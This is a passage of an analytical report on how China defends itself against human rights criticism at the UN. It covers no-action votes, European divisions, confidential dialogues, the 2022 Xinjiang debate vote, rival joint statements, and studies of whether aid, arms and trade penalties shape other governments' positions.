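Human Rights Watch compiled this list and conceded that it could not prove that any particular visit or loan had won China a vote. China was also competing with Taiwan for diplomatic recognition in Africa, so it would have courted many of these governments anyway. Some members needed no persuading. India, for example, always voted with China, perhaps because it didn't want foreigners examining its own conduct in Kashmir.

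The sponsors also made little effort to compete for votes. A Human Rights Watch source said the Clinton administration decided in December 1995 to give the resolution less attention than it had the year before. Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, visited Angola in January 1996 and apparently never asked for its vote. Germany's president went to Ethiopia the same month to sign an aid agreement, apparently also without raising the resolution. The 1996 result suggests that both sides' efforts affected the vote. Votes for no action rose by five, while votes against fell by only two, so China gained mostly from governments that had abstained or had not been members the year before.

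### How Europe split

European governments were the sponsors with the most to lose in trade, and China approached them one at a time. At a summit in Bangkok in March 1996, Premier Li Peng met the leaders of Germany and France. France, which was waiting for a $2.1 billion Chinese order for Airbus jets, tried to arrange a deal in which the Europeans and Americans would drop the resolution. In return, China would reportedly sign and ratify the two main human rights treaties, release some political prisoners and invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The deal collapsed when China would not give a date for ratification. The Europeans then agreed to sponsor the draft, ten days after the session had opened. Li completed the Airbus purchase during a visit to Paris that April, shortly before the vote.

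That summer, a foundation close to Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, held a conference on Tibet with the Dalai Lama's government-in-exile. China closed the foundation's Beijing office, cancelled a visit by Kinkel after the German parliament criticised its human rights record, and warned that German business could suffer. The German government quickly repaired relations. Kinkel went to Beijing in October and raised the cases of two famous prisoners. By the end of the year, German companies had signed several large contracts.

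European governments split in 1997. France refused to co-sponsor a resolution, and Germany, Italy, Spain and Greece followed. Critics called these five governments the "Airbus Club". Denmark then put the draft forward in its own name. Beijing warned the Danes that this would damage political relations and trade, and postponed official visits after the session. China risked little by threatening Denmark because the two countries traded so little, and larger trading partners would still notice. The no-action motion passed by 27 votes to 17.

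Six months later China signed the treaty on economic and social rights. In February 1998 the EU's foreign ministers agreed that no member would sponsor a resolution that year, and the United States also held back. In October China signed the treaty on civil and political rights. The Europeans had obtained much of what France had asked for in 1996, but not a commitment to ratify the second treaty. In the spiral model these signatures were tactical concessions, and China made them while it still faced the threat of a resolution. Human Rights Watch had argued in 1997 that the threat had value even if the draft failed, because China spent so much effort on defeating it.

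When the United States resumed drafting resolutions on China in 1999, most of its allies gave it only partial support. The Europeans voted with Washington but left it to do the lobbying and take the blame. Poland co-sponsored the 1999 text, but the EU governments, Australia, Canada and Japan declined to co-sponsor the next one, as Weschler (2000), Human Rights Watch's UN representative, complained. In 2001 Belgium spoke for the whole EU against China's motion. The motion passed anyway, and according to CBS News' *China Condemnation Canned*, delegates applauded in front of Wei Jingsheng and other exiled dissidents.

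### Talks behind closed doors

Confidential human rights dialogues replaced European resolutions. The EU had opened one with China in 1995, and Australia and Canada started their own around the time they stopped co-sponsoring drafts. Supporters hoped Chinese officials would discuss torture or the death penalty more frankly when nobody was shaming them in public.

China could also use the timing of these talks to its advantage. In 1996 the EU tried for months to hold a round that the two sides had planned for October. In January 1997, as a European working group was about to decide on a resolution, China offered to hold a discussion in mid-February. Some EU governments took this as a reason to wait. According to diplomats, China conceded nothing at the meeting.

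The best evidence on the EU talks comes from Kinzelbach (2015), *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China*, which reconstructs them from classified EU documents and interviews with officials and experts in Europe, China and the United States. According to GPPi (2014), Kinzelbach concluded that Beijing had become much less willing to listen to criticism in private. Supporters of quiet diplomacy had expected the opposite, because years of regular meetings should have built trust. Twenty years of talks also gave Chinese officials plenty of practice in answering European questions.

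Her explanation is partly about timing. In an earlier study, which the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy* summarises, she found that China had not moved far enough along the spiral for persuasion to work, because persuasion needs officials who already accept the norm and can be held to it. She advised the EU to attach conditions again and, above all, to put China's reputation at risk. The events of 1996 and 1997 support her view that threats are useful, but they also show how hard it is for the EU to make one, since any large member can withdraw and be rewarded with a contract.

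Defenders of the dialogues could answer that nobody knows how prisoners would have fared without them. Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that some governments did report positive change, and that these governments all believed they should also raise human rights outside the dialogue. Some other governments kept their talks so quiet that senior officials in their own ministries did not know about them. The EU has continued its dialogue regardless and held the fortieth round with China in Brussels in June 2025. According to the European Union's *Statement of the EU Delegation in China* (2025), the participants first visited South Tyrol, an Italian region with strong protection for its German speakers.

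### A Council with fewer Western votes

China benefited from the redistribution of seats when the Human Rights Council replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006. Western Europe and its partners had held 10 of the Commission's 53 seats, or 19 percent; they hold 7 of the Council's 47, or 15 percent. The combined share of Africa and Asia rose from just over half to 55 percent. Beijing still had to win those governments over, but it now needed fewer votes from elsewhere.

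The Council reviews every UN member's human rights record about every four and a half years, in a process called the Universal Periodic Review. China cannot block its own review with a no-action motion. Other governments question its delegation for a few hours and make recommendations, but nobody votes on its record. China then decides which recommendations to accept.

Any UN member may speak at a review, and the speakers share a fixed amount of time. At China's review in January 2024, about 160 governments signed up and each had roughly 45 seconds. Friendly speakers used theirs to praise China's development and encourage it to continue. A critic who wanted to raise Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong had about 15 seconds for each. Friendly governments could limit criticism just by signing up, because every extra speaker shortened the critics' time. They also filled the official record with recommendations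 that China could easily accept.

Even so, China rejected 30 percent of recommendations in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2018, according to *Some progress but further action needed to hold China accountable* (2024). The report is by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organisation that helps activists use UN bodies. China rejected every recommendation about the Uyghur region and Muslim minorities. After three decades of talking about rights, Chinese officials showed little sign of the self-entrapment that the spiral model predicts.

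### Keeping critics out of the room

The boomerang depends on activists reaching an international audience. At the UN, a non-governmental organisation can speak in the Human Rights Council only if it has consultative status, which it applies for through a committee of 19 governments in New York. Committee members, which have long included China, can delay an application from session to session by asking further questions.

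Chinese delegates often object to how applicants for UN status write about Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong. According to Tsering, China opposed one organisation in January 2024 because it had not used what China called UN terminology for Tibet, even though the organisation did not work on human rights. American diplomats protested in 2020 that such demands amount to censorship. The demands affect far more groups than those China manages to delay, since any charity that hopes for UN status has a reason to check its website before applying.

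Beijing also has its own organisations with consultative status, which diplomats call GONGOs (government-organised non-governmental organisations). One of them, the China Society for Human Rights Studies, has close ties to the state's publicity officials. Its representatives can use speaking time that the Council sets aside for civil society to defend government policy. A delegate who knows little about China may see this as a disagreement among Chinese citizens. Many countries have such organisations, but independent Chinese groups cannot operate freely at home or easily travel to Geneva to contradict Beijing's.

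Chinese activists who try to reach the UN in Geneva take a serious risk. In September 2013, police stopped Cao Shunli at Beijing airport on her way to a training course in Geneva, a few weeks before China's second periodic review. She had campaigned for ordinary citizens to have a say in the report China submits for the review. She fell ill in detention and died in March 2014.

Exile offers only partial protection. In September 2026 Carmen Lau and Anna Kwok, two Hong Kong activists living abroad, spoke at the Council. The Hong Kong authorities had put a bounty of HK$1 million on each of them. ISHR's *Hong Kong defenders highlight transnational repression* (2026) recounts Lau's description of letters sent to her neighbours in Britain, which contained sexually explicit AI-generated images of her and urged them to hand her over to the Chinese embassy. Kwok told the Council that her 70-year-old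 father had been imprisoned in Hong Kong in retaliation for her work. Lau did not prove who had sent the letters, but activists deciding whether to testify will hear about such cases. Those with relatives still in China have the most to fear, and they are often also the people who know most about what is happening there.

### The Xinjiang report and the vote of October 2022

The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) was harder for China to stop, because it can publish without a vote. On 31 August 2022, minutes before Michelle Bachelet's term as High Commissioner ended, OHCHR released its assessment of Xinjiang. Its staff had not been able to investigate freely in the region and relied on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images, and interviews with 40 people who had direct knowledge of events there. They concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims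 might amount to crimes against humanity.

China had lobbied hard to stop the report's publication, and it dismissed the findings when they came out. But critics now had a judgment from inside the UN system that nobody could attribute to an American or Uyghur organisation. By late 2024, speakers in the Council had referred to the report more than 150 times, by ISHR's count.

A group of Western governments then asked the Council to discuss the report. They did not propose a condemnation or an investigation. Their draft asked only for a debate at the next session, and it was the first formal proposal on China in the Council's sixteen years. On 6 October 2022 it failed by 17 votes to 19, with 11 abstentions. Human Rights Voices lists how each member voted. Sorted by the UN's regional groups, the votes were:

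| Region | For a debate | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and partners | Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States | None | None |
| Eastern Europe | Czech Republic, Lithuania, Montenegro, Poland | None | Armenia, Ukraine |
| Latin America | Honduras, Paraguay | Bolivia, Cuba, Venezuela | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| Africa | Somalia | Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Eritrea, Gabon, Mauritania, Namibia, Senegal, Sudan | Benin, Gambia, Libya, Malawi |
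| Asia and the Pacific | Japan, Marshall Islands, South Korea | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Nepal, Pakistan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan | India, Malaysia |

A few governments decided the outcome. The draft would have passed if two opponents or three abstainers had voted for it instead. Ukraine declared its support afterwards, too late to change the official result. Had it voted in favor, the count would have been 18 to 19, and one opponent switching sides would have been enough to pass the draft.

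Shared religion won the Uyghurs little support. Seventeen members of the Council also belonged to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim countries. Twelve of them voted against a debate, four abstained and only Somalia voted for one. Turkey, which belongs to the organisation but did not sit on the Council, supported the proposal.

Human Rights Watch (2022) found the narrow margin encouraging. No government argued that the report was wrong or endorsed Beijing's claim that the camps were for vocational training. Mexico and Argentina said they preferred dialogue, although the draft proposed a debate. Indonesia said it could not close its eyes to the plight of the Uyghurs, but voted no. These explanations suggest that several governments wanted neither to defend China's conduct nor to be seen opposing Beijing.

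A vote on Russia the next day shows how unusual that reluctance was. The Council appointed an expert to monitor repression inside Russia by 17 votes to 6, with 24 abstentions. Western governments gathered exactly as many votes as they had against China, for a much stronger measure. The difference lay in the rest of the Council, where many governments that would only abstain on Russia's behalf had been ready to vote no for China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had made it unpopular, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Still, Western countries did not need a majority of the Council in order to win. They needed the undecided governments to stay neutral, and on China too many of them would not. (Whether Chinese money explains their choices is a statistical question, and the next section takes it up.)

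After the draft failed, its sponsors turned to joint statements. Ten of them issued one in Geneva to mark the report's second anniversary (Core Group on Xinjiang, *Item 4*, 2024). China has not carried out the report's recommendations, as both Britain (in mid-2026) and Human Rights Watch (2026) have told the Council.

### Rival statements

A joint statement needs no majority and has no legal effect. A diplomat reads it out, or a mission issues it, on behalf of all the signatory governments. Critics of China's policy in Xinjiang began using joint statements in earnest in 2019, and China organised replies. Most of these exchanges have taken place in the General Assembly's Third Committee, but the first row below covers two letters to the Human Rights Council in Geneva.

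| Date | Critics' subject | Critics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (letters) | Xinjiang | 22 | 37, later 50 |
| October 2019 | Xinjiang | 23 | 54 |
| October 2020 | Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Tibet | 39 | 45 on Xinjiang, 55 on Hong Kong |
| October 2021 | Xinjiang | 43 | 62 |
| October 2022 | Xinjiang | 50 | 66 |
| October 2023 | Xinjiang | 51 | 72 |
| October 2024 | Xinjiang, Tibet | 15 | 80 |
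| November 2025 | China as a whole | 15 | No figure |
| December 2026 | China as a whole | 13 | 89 |

On 5 December 2026 the United States issued the latest critical statement, on behalf of 13 countries. It focused on a new law on "ethnic unity", which the signatories feared would extend the repression in Xinjiang and Tibet to minorities across the country and intimidate exiles abroad. China replied that it and 88 other countries had signed a statement calling these matters its internal affairs. Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. accusations on human rights* (2026) quotes China's spokesperson as saying that a "handful of Western countries" were interfering and that their interference "finds little support".

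The defenders' totals should be treated with some caution. China announces many of them itself, and in some years it listed governments that did not know they had signed, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Signing also requires very little of a government. But a few false entries cannot explain the growth from 54 to 89 in seven years. The Gambia and Kenya, for example, both backed China's side in 2024, although The Gambia had abstained in the 2022 Council vote and ISHR had counted Kenya among the African governments that usually lean towards human rights. Even so, about 90 of the UN's 193 members signed neither statement in 2026.

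The drop on the critics' side is harder to explain. The number of signatories fell from 51 to 15 within a year, too suddenly to be explained by a gradual loss of interest. The 2024 signatories were the ten governments of the Core Group on Xinjiang plus France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand. This suggests that Australia, which led the statement, worked with a small group and did not try to collect 50 names. The subject may also have put some governments off, since this was the first joint statement in the Third Committee for years to criticise China's treatment of Tibetans. Tsering thought the text too general, but was sure that even the fifteen had needed long negotiations to agree on it.

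The following year's total was again 15, but only Australia, Britain, Japan, Lithuania and the United States appear on both lists. France, Germany and the Nordic countries dropped out, and countries such as Albania, Israel, Paraguay and Ukraine took their place, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *Joint Statement on the Human Rights Situation in China* (2025). Eleven of those fifteen signed again in 2026, when Canada and the Marshall Islands joined them, as Newsroom America's *Thirteen Nations Condemn Worsening China Human Rights Abuses at UN* (2026) shows. Of the thirteen, only Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belong to the EU.

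Most European governments have kept criticising China, however. At the Council's session in autumn 2025, Germany, Sweden, Finland, Ireland and Switzerland each raised Tibet in their own names, according to the International Campaign for Tibet. In March 2026 the EU spoke for its 27 members in Geneva. The published *EU Statement at UNHRC61* (2026) is longer and more specific than the American-led statement. It covers forced labour, torture, sterilisation and Tibetan boarding schools and names 40 detained people, although the EU's diplomat read out a shortened version. The Czech Republic, which signed in New York in 2025 but not in 2026, criticised the ethnic unity law in its own name in Geneva that summer, as did Canada and Australia, according to the Central Tibetan Administration's *States Condemn China’s Human Rights Violations* (2026).

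At least 37 governments criticised China at the UN in 2026, counting the EU's members and the other ten signatories of the December statement. This is well above 13 but below the 51 of 2023. The comparison somewhat overstates support for the criticism, because a common EU text includes governments that might never have signed a joint statement by themselves.

European governments may have stayed off the American lists because of tensions with the United States rather than fear of China. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Council in February 2025, and European governments were quarrelling with him over trade and Ukraine. Some may have preferred not to endorse an American text on human rights then. They could also have feared Chinese retaliation, but that would not easily explain why they criticised China at greater length in Geneva. China benefits from the division in either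 case, because journalists report 13 against 89 and few readers will add up the separate European speeches.

The loss of smaller countries outside Europe is more serious for the critics. In 2023 Eswatini, Liberia, Guatemala, Paraguay, Fiji, Nauru and Palau all sided with them. Five of the seven then had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing, so they had less to lose. Nauru switched to Beijing three months later. Of the seven, only Palau signed in 2026, and the others are not covered by a common EU statement. Their absence makes it easier for China to present the criticism as a Western complaint.

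## Do money and arms explain who sides with China?

After the Human Rights Council voted in October 2022 not to debate Xinjiang, many commentators attributed the result to China's loans and its Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of roads, ports and railways abroad that it launched in 2013. They did not distinguish between three possibilities. China may reward governments that support it. It may punish governments that criticise it, which would also keep others quiet. Or many governments may side with China without any reward or threat, because a UN body that investigates China could later investigate them.

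Direct proof of a bargain is rare because neither side has a reason to publish it. Brookings, an American think tank, conceded in a 2018 study of China's tactics at the UN that tangible evidence of pressure on other countries' votes is hard to collect. Researchers have therefore looked at whether governments that receive more from China vote with it more often than similar governments that receive less. They should if China buys support, but if shared interest explains everything, the money should make no difference.

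### Aid and emergency loans

The broadest test is *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order* (Lang and Steinert, 2025), which collected more than 1,500 Council resolutions from 2006 to 2023. The Council adopts most resolutions without a vote, so only 485 show where each government stood. The analysis of votes stops at 2020 because the data on the members themselves end that year.

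Lang and Steinert scored how far each resolution supported human rights so that they could separate China's influence from a government's own leanings. Their main score is the average human rights record of the resolution's sponsors, based on an index of torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. For the second score, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the main principles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as keywords, and a program counted how often those words occurred close together in each resolution. The third score records whether the Council member with the best human rights record voted yes. The three scores broadly agree, but the main one partly measures whether a resolution came from the West, because Western governments tend to have good records.

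By that score, China was the large country least inclined to support resolutions friendly to human rights. Among all members, only Burundi and Venezuela ranked lower. China and the United States voted the same way on two of the 189 resolutions on which both voted.

Lang and Steinert then asked whether a Chinese yes vote has more influence on governments that receive Chinese money. They tested this with an interaction term, which measures how much one factor's effect depends on another. One form of Chinese money was emergency loans to governments in financial trouble, which the study calls bailouts. Among members without such a loan, a Chinese yes vote was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of voting yes, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The interaction term for bailouts was 0.419, so the rise was 42 points larger among members with a loan, or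 about 47 points in all.

The extra 42 points shrank to 14 when Lang and Steinert compared members voting on the same resolution and allowed for the effects of wealth, population and type of government on how members responded to China. That difference is still substantial and statistically significant. Ordinary Chinese aid showed the same pattern, but only for countries that received a lot of it.

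Lang and Steinert found that none of four gestures of friendship made a Council member more likely to vote with China: Belt and Road membership, diplomatic visits, sister cities, and Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture abroad with Beijing's support. Belt and Road membership is a poor guide to who gets Chinese money, because signing an agreement requires little of a country and may bring it little. Nearly three quarters of the Council's members in 2022 had signed one, including Poland and the Czech Republic, which both voted for the Xinjiang debate.

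Lang and Steinert do not claim to have shown that money changes votes. They account for each government's human rights record to address the possibility that China simply lends to repressive governments. But a new leader who wants closer relations with Beijing may both seek a loan and change the country's votes, which would make the loan look like the cause.

A limit on Council membership helps with part of this problem. No government may serve more than two consecutive terms, so China had to give up its seat for a year in 2013 and again in 2020. Researchers used this rule to compare votes on resolutions that return to the Council in identical form, and found that other members voted differently when China was on the Council. Since China did not choose when to leave, this is better evidence that it influences other members. It does not show whether China influences them by paying, persuading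 or frightening them.

Studies of votes elsewhere in the UN have had mixed results. Wang (2022), in *Assessing China's Economic and Political Power Play*, reviewed three of them. The first linked trade with China to voting with it on human rights resolutions about particular countries. The second found an effect from aid but not from trade. In the third, trade predicted support for China more clearly on economic questions than on Tibet and Taiwan. Wang objected that General Assembly votes, which two of these studies used, are mostly symbolic and often have little to do with what Beijing wants. Wang instead studied which governments publicly backed China over Xinjiang and over the security law it imposed on Hong Kong in 2020, and found that countries that received more Chinese aid were more likely to do so.

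Lang and Steinert also argue that China has changed what the Council's resolutions are about. In 2017 the Council adopted the first resolution that China had sponsored alone, on the contribution of development to human rights, and three more followed by 2020. They used a computer program to sort the language of all the resolutions put to a vote into 20 topics. The topic closest to China's four resolutions, which includes words such as "cooperation", "dialogue" and "mutual", grew steadily from 2013 and made up more than a tenth of the average resolution by 2020. A topic about the death penalty peaked in 2015 and then declined.

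This is weaker evidence than the voting results. The most distinctive words in the "cooperation" topic also include "reprisals" and "intimidation", which are more typical of resolutions that protect activists, so the topic's growth may reflect more than China's agenda. The program also covered only resolutions that went to a vote, so a topic could grow because governments had begun to disagree about it.

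Support for resolutions that criticise a particular country has also fallen since about 2013, mainly because members changed how they voted. China launched the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013, but belonging to it did not predict how a country voted, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Weapons and the Xinjiang vote

Hendrix and Noland (2023), in *The West Versus Beijing?*, studied only the October 2022 vote and reached a different answer. They tested 14 possible explanations, which can be combined in 16,384 ways. They ran all the combinations and gave more weight to those that fitted the votes better. For each factor, this produces a rough probability that it belongs in the explanation:

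| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Chinese arms transfers, 2012–2022 | 0.99 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.91 |
| NATO membership | 0.56 |
| Share of exports going to China | 0.37 |
| Belt and Road membership | 0.29 |
| Other defence pact with the United States | 0.18 |
| Share of exports going to the United States | 0.12 |
| Own record on torture and killings | 0.09 |
| Muslim majority or membership of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 0.09 |
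| Debt to China | 0.08 |
| Persecuted minority or separatist conflict at home | 0.08 |
| Income per person | 0.08 |
| Balance of trade and payments with the world | 0.08 |
| American arms transfers | 0.08 |

Sixteen members of the Council had received Chinese weapons in the previous decade. Thirteen of them voted against a debate, and Benin, Malawi and Malaysia abstained. All ten NATO members on the Council voted for it. Hendrix and Noland estimate that a country without Chinese weapons had a 21% chance of voting no, compared with 57% for a country that had received as many as Bolivia, which had received more than most members.

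A government that relies on China for spare parts and training has reason to avoid offending it. But receiving Chinese weapons may also be a sign of poor relations with the West. The European Union bans arms sales to Sudan and Venezuela, for example, so their governments have to buy elsewhere, and they were unlikely to vote with Europe anyway. Whether a country had received any Chinese weapons also mattered slightly more than how many it had received. If the weapons themselves secured loyalty, we would expect larger deliveries to secure more of it.

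Hendrix and Noland knew of no public evidence that China had traded arms for votes. They estimated that Chinese arms accounted for about a quarter of democracy's effect on the vote, because less democratic governments are more likely to receive them. Their model gave Somalia, an undemocratic country outside NATO, only a 3 percent chance of voting for the debate. Somalia voted for it, even though it had signed China's 2019 letter defending its Xinjiang policy.

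### Governments with their own reasons

Some governments would probably support China without being paid. Lang and Steinert found that members with bad human rights records at home tended to oppose resolutions friendly to human rights. In the 2022 vote, democracy predicted how governments voted much better than their records on torture and killings did. But the two overlap so heavily that the record may add little once the type of government is known.

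Hendrix and Noland found almost no support for a narrower version of this explanation once they allowed for other factors. In this version, countries with separatist conflicts or persecuted minorities side with China because they fear that a debate on Xinjiang would set a precedent for them. Worry about Kashmir may explain India's votes, but such fears do not explain how the Council as a whole voted.

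China can also usually count on support from the Like-Minded Group, a loose bloc of developing countries, according to Chatham House, a British research institute. One Asian interviewee told the institute that if China brings jobs, "that is part of human rights too". The remark fits two of the explanations, since the speaker may sincerely believe that development comes first or may be grateful for Chinese investment, and may not have separated the two.

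The Council's divisions also extend beyond China. *Kongruenzen im Abstimmungsverhalten mit Deutschland und China im UN-Menschenrechtsrat 2025* (Ultes 2026) shows that Germany supported only 13 of the 25 resolutions the Council adopted by vote in 2025. Elected governments that are weakening democracy at home have moved closer to autocracies on the most intrusive measures, which benefits Beijing even if Beijing did nothing to cause it.

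Muslim-majority countries supplied 23 of the 50 signatures on China's 2019 letter, though their governments seemed to have the most reason to object to what was happening in Xinjiang. A comparative study of the signatories scored each country from 0 to 1 on seven conditions, including aid, exports, military contacts and how closely its political system resembled China's. It concluded that having a political system similar to China's was decisive for the Muslim-majority countries, and Chinese aid was decisive for the others.

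The scores support only part of that conclusion. Muslim-majority signatories averaged 0.74 for similarity to China's political system, only slightly above the other signatories' 0.66. The two groups differed more clearly in aid, measured by the number of development projects China had financed. Muslim-majority signatories averaged less than 0.5 and the others 0.87. This is unsurprising, since several Muslim-majority signatories are oil-rich Gulf states with little need for aid. Because the study left out governments that did not sign, it can show how the two groups differ but not what made either group sign.

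Dislike of political Islam may explain some of the most enthusiastic support. Hoffman (2021), in *Why do some Muslim-majority countries support China's crackdown on Muslims?*, points out that the rulers of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt fear Islamist movements that challenge their legitimacy. China described its policy in Xinjiang as a fight against extremism, language these governments already used about their opponents. All three have arrested Uyghur exiles and deported them to China. Hoffman accepts that trade and oil matter too. But a government that only wanted to protect its trade could have kept quiet, and these three praised the policy.

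### What happens to critics

China has often threatened its critics, as it did Denmark in 1997, and in 2021 it imposed sanctions on European politicians. The Dalai Lama's travels offer a way to test whether China carries out such threats. Beijing regards Tibet's exiled spiritual leader as a separatist and warns foreign leaders not to receive him, but some have received him anyway.

*Paying a Visit* (Fuchs and Klann, 2010) examined exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether exports fell below the expected level after a meeting with the Dalai Lama.

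From 2002 to 2008, when a country's head of state or government received the Dalai Lama, its exports to China fell by 8.1 or 16.9 percent, depending on the statistical method. Meetings with lower-ranking politicians had no additional effect, and visits in which he met no officials had no effect. The losses were mainly in machinery and transport equipment and had disappeared by the second year after the meeting. Fuchs and Klann found no reliable effect before 2002, when China's economy was smaller. The journal version, *Paying a visit* (Fuchs and Klann 2013), kept these main findings.

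The cause could run the other way, since leaders whose countries sell a lot to China may avoid meeting the Dalai Lama. To address this, Fuchs and Klann used three factors that make a meeting more likely but should not affect trade directly: the Dalai Lama's trips to each country, the length of his stay and the number of local groups supporting Tibet. They still found a loss, and it was somewhat larger. The method is imperfect, because active Tibet groups can annoy Chinese customers even without a meeting. After protesters disrupted the Olympic torch relay in Paris in 2008, for example, some people in China called for a boycott of French goods.

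Some of the penalties were very public. In 2008, China cancelled a summit with the EU after the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, announced that he would meet the Dalai Lama. Early the next year, two Chinese trade missions skipped France, and the first signed deals worth $15 billion elsewhere in Europe. Premier Wen Jiabao left France out of his European tour and remarked, "We all know why." Relations recovered after the French government declared that it regarded Tibet as part of China. In 2002, China had punished Mongolia by closing the only railway between the two countries, but it reopened the line after a day.

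Such penalties may matter most to governments that have not yet suffered them. Until 1999, the presidents of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico received the Dalai Lama when he visited. On later trips, up to 2006, he met only less senior politicians. Chilean media suspected that President Michelle Bachelet avoided him in 2006 because of trade talks with China. Fuchs and Klann's export figures cannot show any such deterrence, because a government that avoids a meeting loses no trade.

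China punished Norway for longer. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer imprisoned for his political views. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government doesn't control the committee's choices. China nevertheless cancelled meetings, froze talks on a trade agreement and unofficially restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, as the Taipei Times (2013) reported.

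*Too big to fault?*, an economic study, used data from other countries to estimate how Norway's exports might have developed without the prize. By that comparison, Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports to China from 2011 to 2013, including $125 million to $176 million in fish. The total loss was less than 0.1 percent of Norway's economic output in those years, and exports had returned to normal by 2014.

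Other figures make the punishment look milder. NewsInEnglish.no's *China trade rises despite boycott* reported that Norwegian exports to China rose by more than 50 percent from 2010 to 2014. Both findings can be true, because exports could have grown less than they otherwise would have. Traders also sent Norwegian salmon to China through other countries. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a master's thesis from a Norwegian business school, estimated this trade at up to $560 million, which makes the direct loss smaller still.

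The political effect was larger than the economic one. *Too big to fault?* found that Norway voted with China more often on UN human rights resolutions immediately after the prize. When the Dalai Lama came to Oslo in 2014, Norwegian ministers did not meet him. Norway and China restored normal relations in December 2016, after Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". *Did Oslo Kowtow to Beijing?*, by Stone Fish and Ringen, is part of the debate about whether Norway conceded too much.

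Norway's silence ended in July 2019, when it signed the first joint letter criticising China over Xinjiang. In 2022 it co-sponsored the proposal for a debate. Having many allies probably made this easier, since China could not single Norway out as it had in 2010. Lithuania took a greater risk on its own in 2021, when it let Taiwan open an office in its capital despite expecting Chinese retaliation. The next year it voted for the Xinjiang debate.

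The European Union is more exposed to pressure on a single member because its joint foreign policy statements require unanimity. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement on China's human rights record at the UN Human Rights Council, calling the criticism unconstructive. It was the first time the EU had failed to make such a statement there. Ten months earlier COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, had bought a majority stake in the company that runs the port of Piraeus, near Athens.

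Nobody has shown that China asked for the veto, and the Greek government had its own quarrels with the EU over the terms of its rescue loans. But the case shows why it is hard to tell reward from punishment, since a government may side with China out of gratitude for a large investment or fear of losing it. Hungary blocked another EU statement, on Hong Kong, in April 2021, which Wang attributes to Hungary's economic interests. Greece and Hungary both belong to NATO, so the perfect NATO record in the 2022 vote should not be taken as a general rule.

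### Why the studies disagree

The two main studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of the resolutions Lang and Steinert analysed dealt with matters other than China's own conduct, such as foreign debt, mercenaries and Israeli settlements. A poor government can please Beijing on these without giving up much. Hendrix and Noland looked at a vote on China itself, when Western governments were also lobbying hard. Aid might have more influence on the first kind of vote than on the second.

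The studies also measured money differently. Lang and Steinert used aid received each year and emergency loans, while Hendrix and Noland used debt to China in 2017. A government negotiating a new loan has more reason to be careful than one that owes China a lot but expects nothing more from it. Lang and Steinert did not test weapons. If the same governments receive both aid and arms, each study may have attributed to one an effect that was partly due to the other. Both studies did test Belt and Road membership, and neither found that it reliably predicted votes.

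The 2022 vote also provides very little data. Hendrix and Noland's final estimates rest on 46 governments, and many of the possible causes overlap. For example, democracies are more likely to belong to NATO and less likely to receive Chinese weapons. No statistical method can cleanly separate their effects with so few cases. Lang and Steinert had more than 14,000 individual votes, but the same governments voted repeatedly, so these votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would.

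China's most dependable supporters probably side with it mainly because they share its interests. Cuba, Eritrea and Venezuela would be very unlikely to vote to examine China's record even if they received nothing from it. Aid, loans and arms more likely affect governments that could vote either way or abstain. The evidence that they do is reasonably good for votes in general but weaker for the Xinjiang vote. That vote was so close, though, that even modest influence over a few of these governments could have decided the outcome.

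There is clearer evidence on how China's punishment affects trade than on how it affects votes. Some of China's critics have lost trade, but the measured losses were small or short-lived. The prospect of such losses may still deter a leader from holding a symbolic meeting that brings few benefits at home. It explains less well why dozens of governments sign statements supporting China, because a government that only feared retaliation could stay silent, as many do.

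## How does Beijing use the argument from sovereignty?

Governments that side with China at the UN need a reason they can give in public, whatever their real motives. Beijing offers them the argument that how a state treats people inside its borders is its own business, so foreign criticism is interference. This sovereignty argument is much older than China's overseas loans. In the 1950s and 1960s, Chinese officials and scholars already argued that capitalist countries used human rights as a pretext for intervening in socialist ones, as Chen recounts in *China's Challenge to the International Human Rights Regime* (2019).

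After Tiananmen, the government developed the idea into a full argument in its 1991 white paper, *Human Rights in China*. According to GPPi's *China's White Paper on Human Rights* (2016), the 1991 paper still defines the main features of Chinese human rights diplomacy.

### The argument as Beijing makes it

The legal part relies on Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The white paper counts human rights among these matters because each state has to protect them through its own laws. It adds that the General Assembly has repeatedly declared intervention inadmissible and told states not to exploit human rights issues to pressure others. In the translation by SWB, the BBC's digest of foreign broadcasts, non-interference is "of course applicable to the field of human rights as well".

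The white paper's first chapter says that between 1840 and 1949 foreign powers fought hundreds of wars against China, forced more than 1,100 unequal treaties on it and ran districts of Chinese cities as states within a state. It concludes that Chinese people had no secure rights until they had an independent state, and that anything that weakens the state endangers those rights. A reader who accepts this will see a foreign resolution about Chinese prisons as a continuation of the same history.

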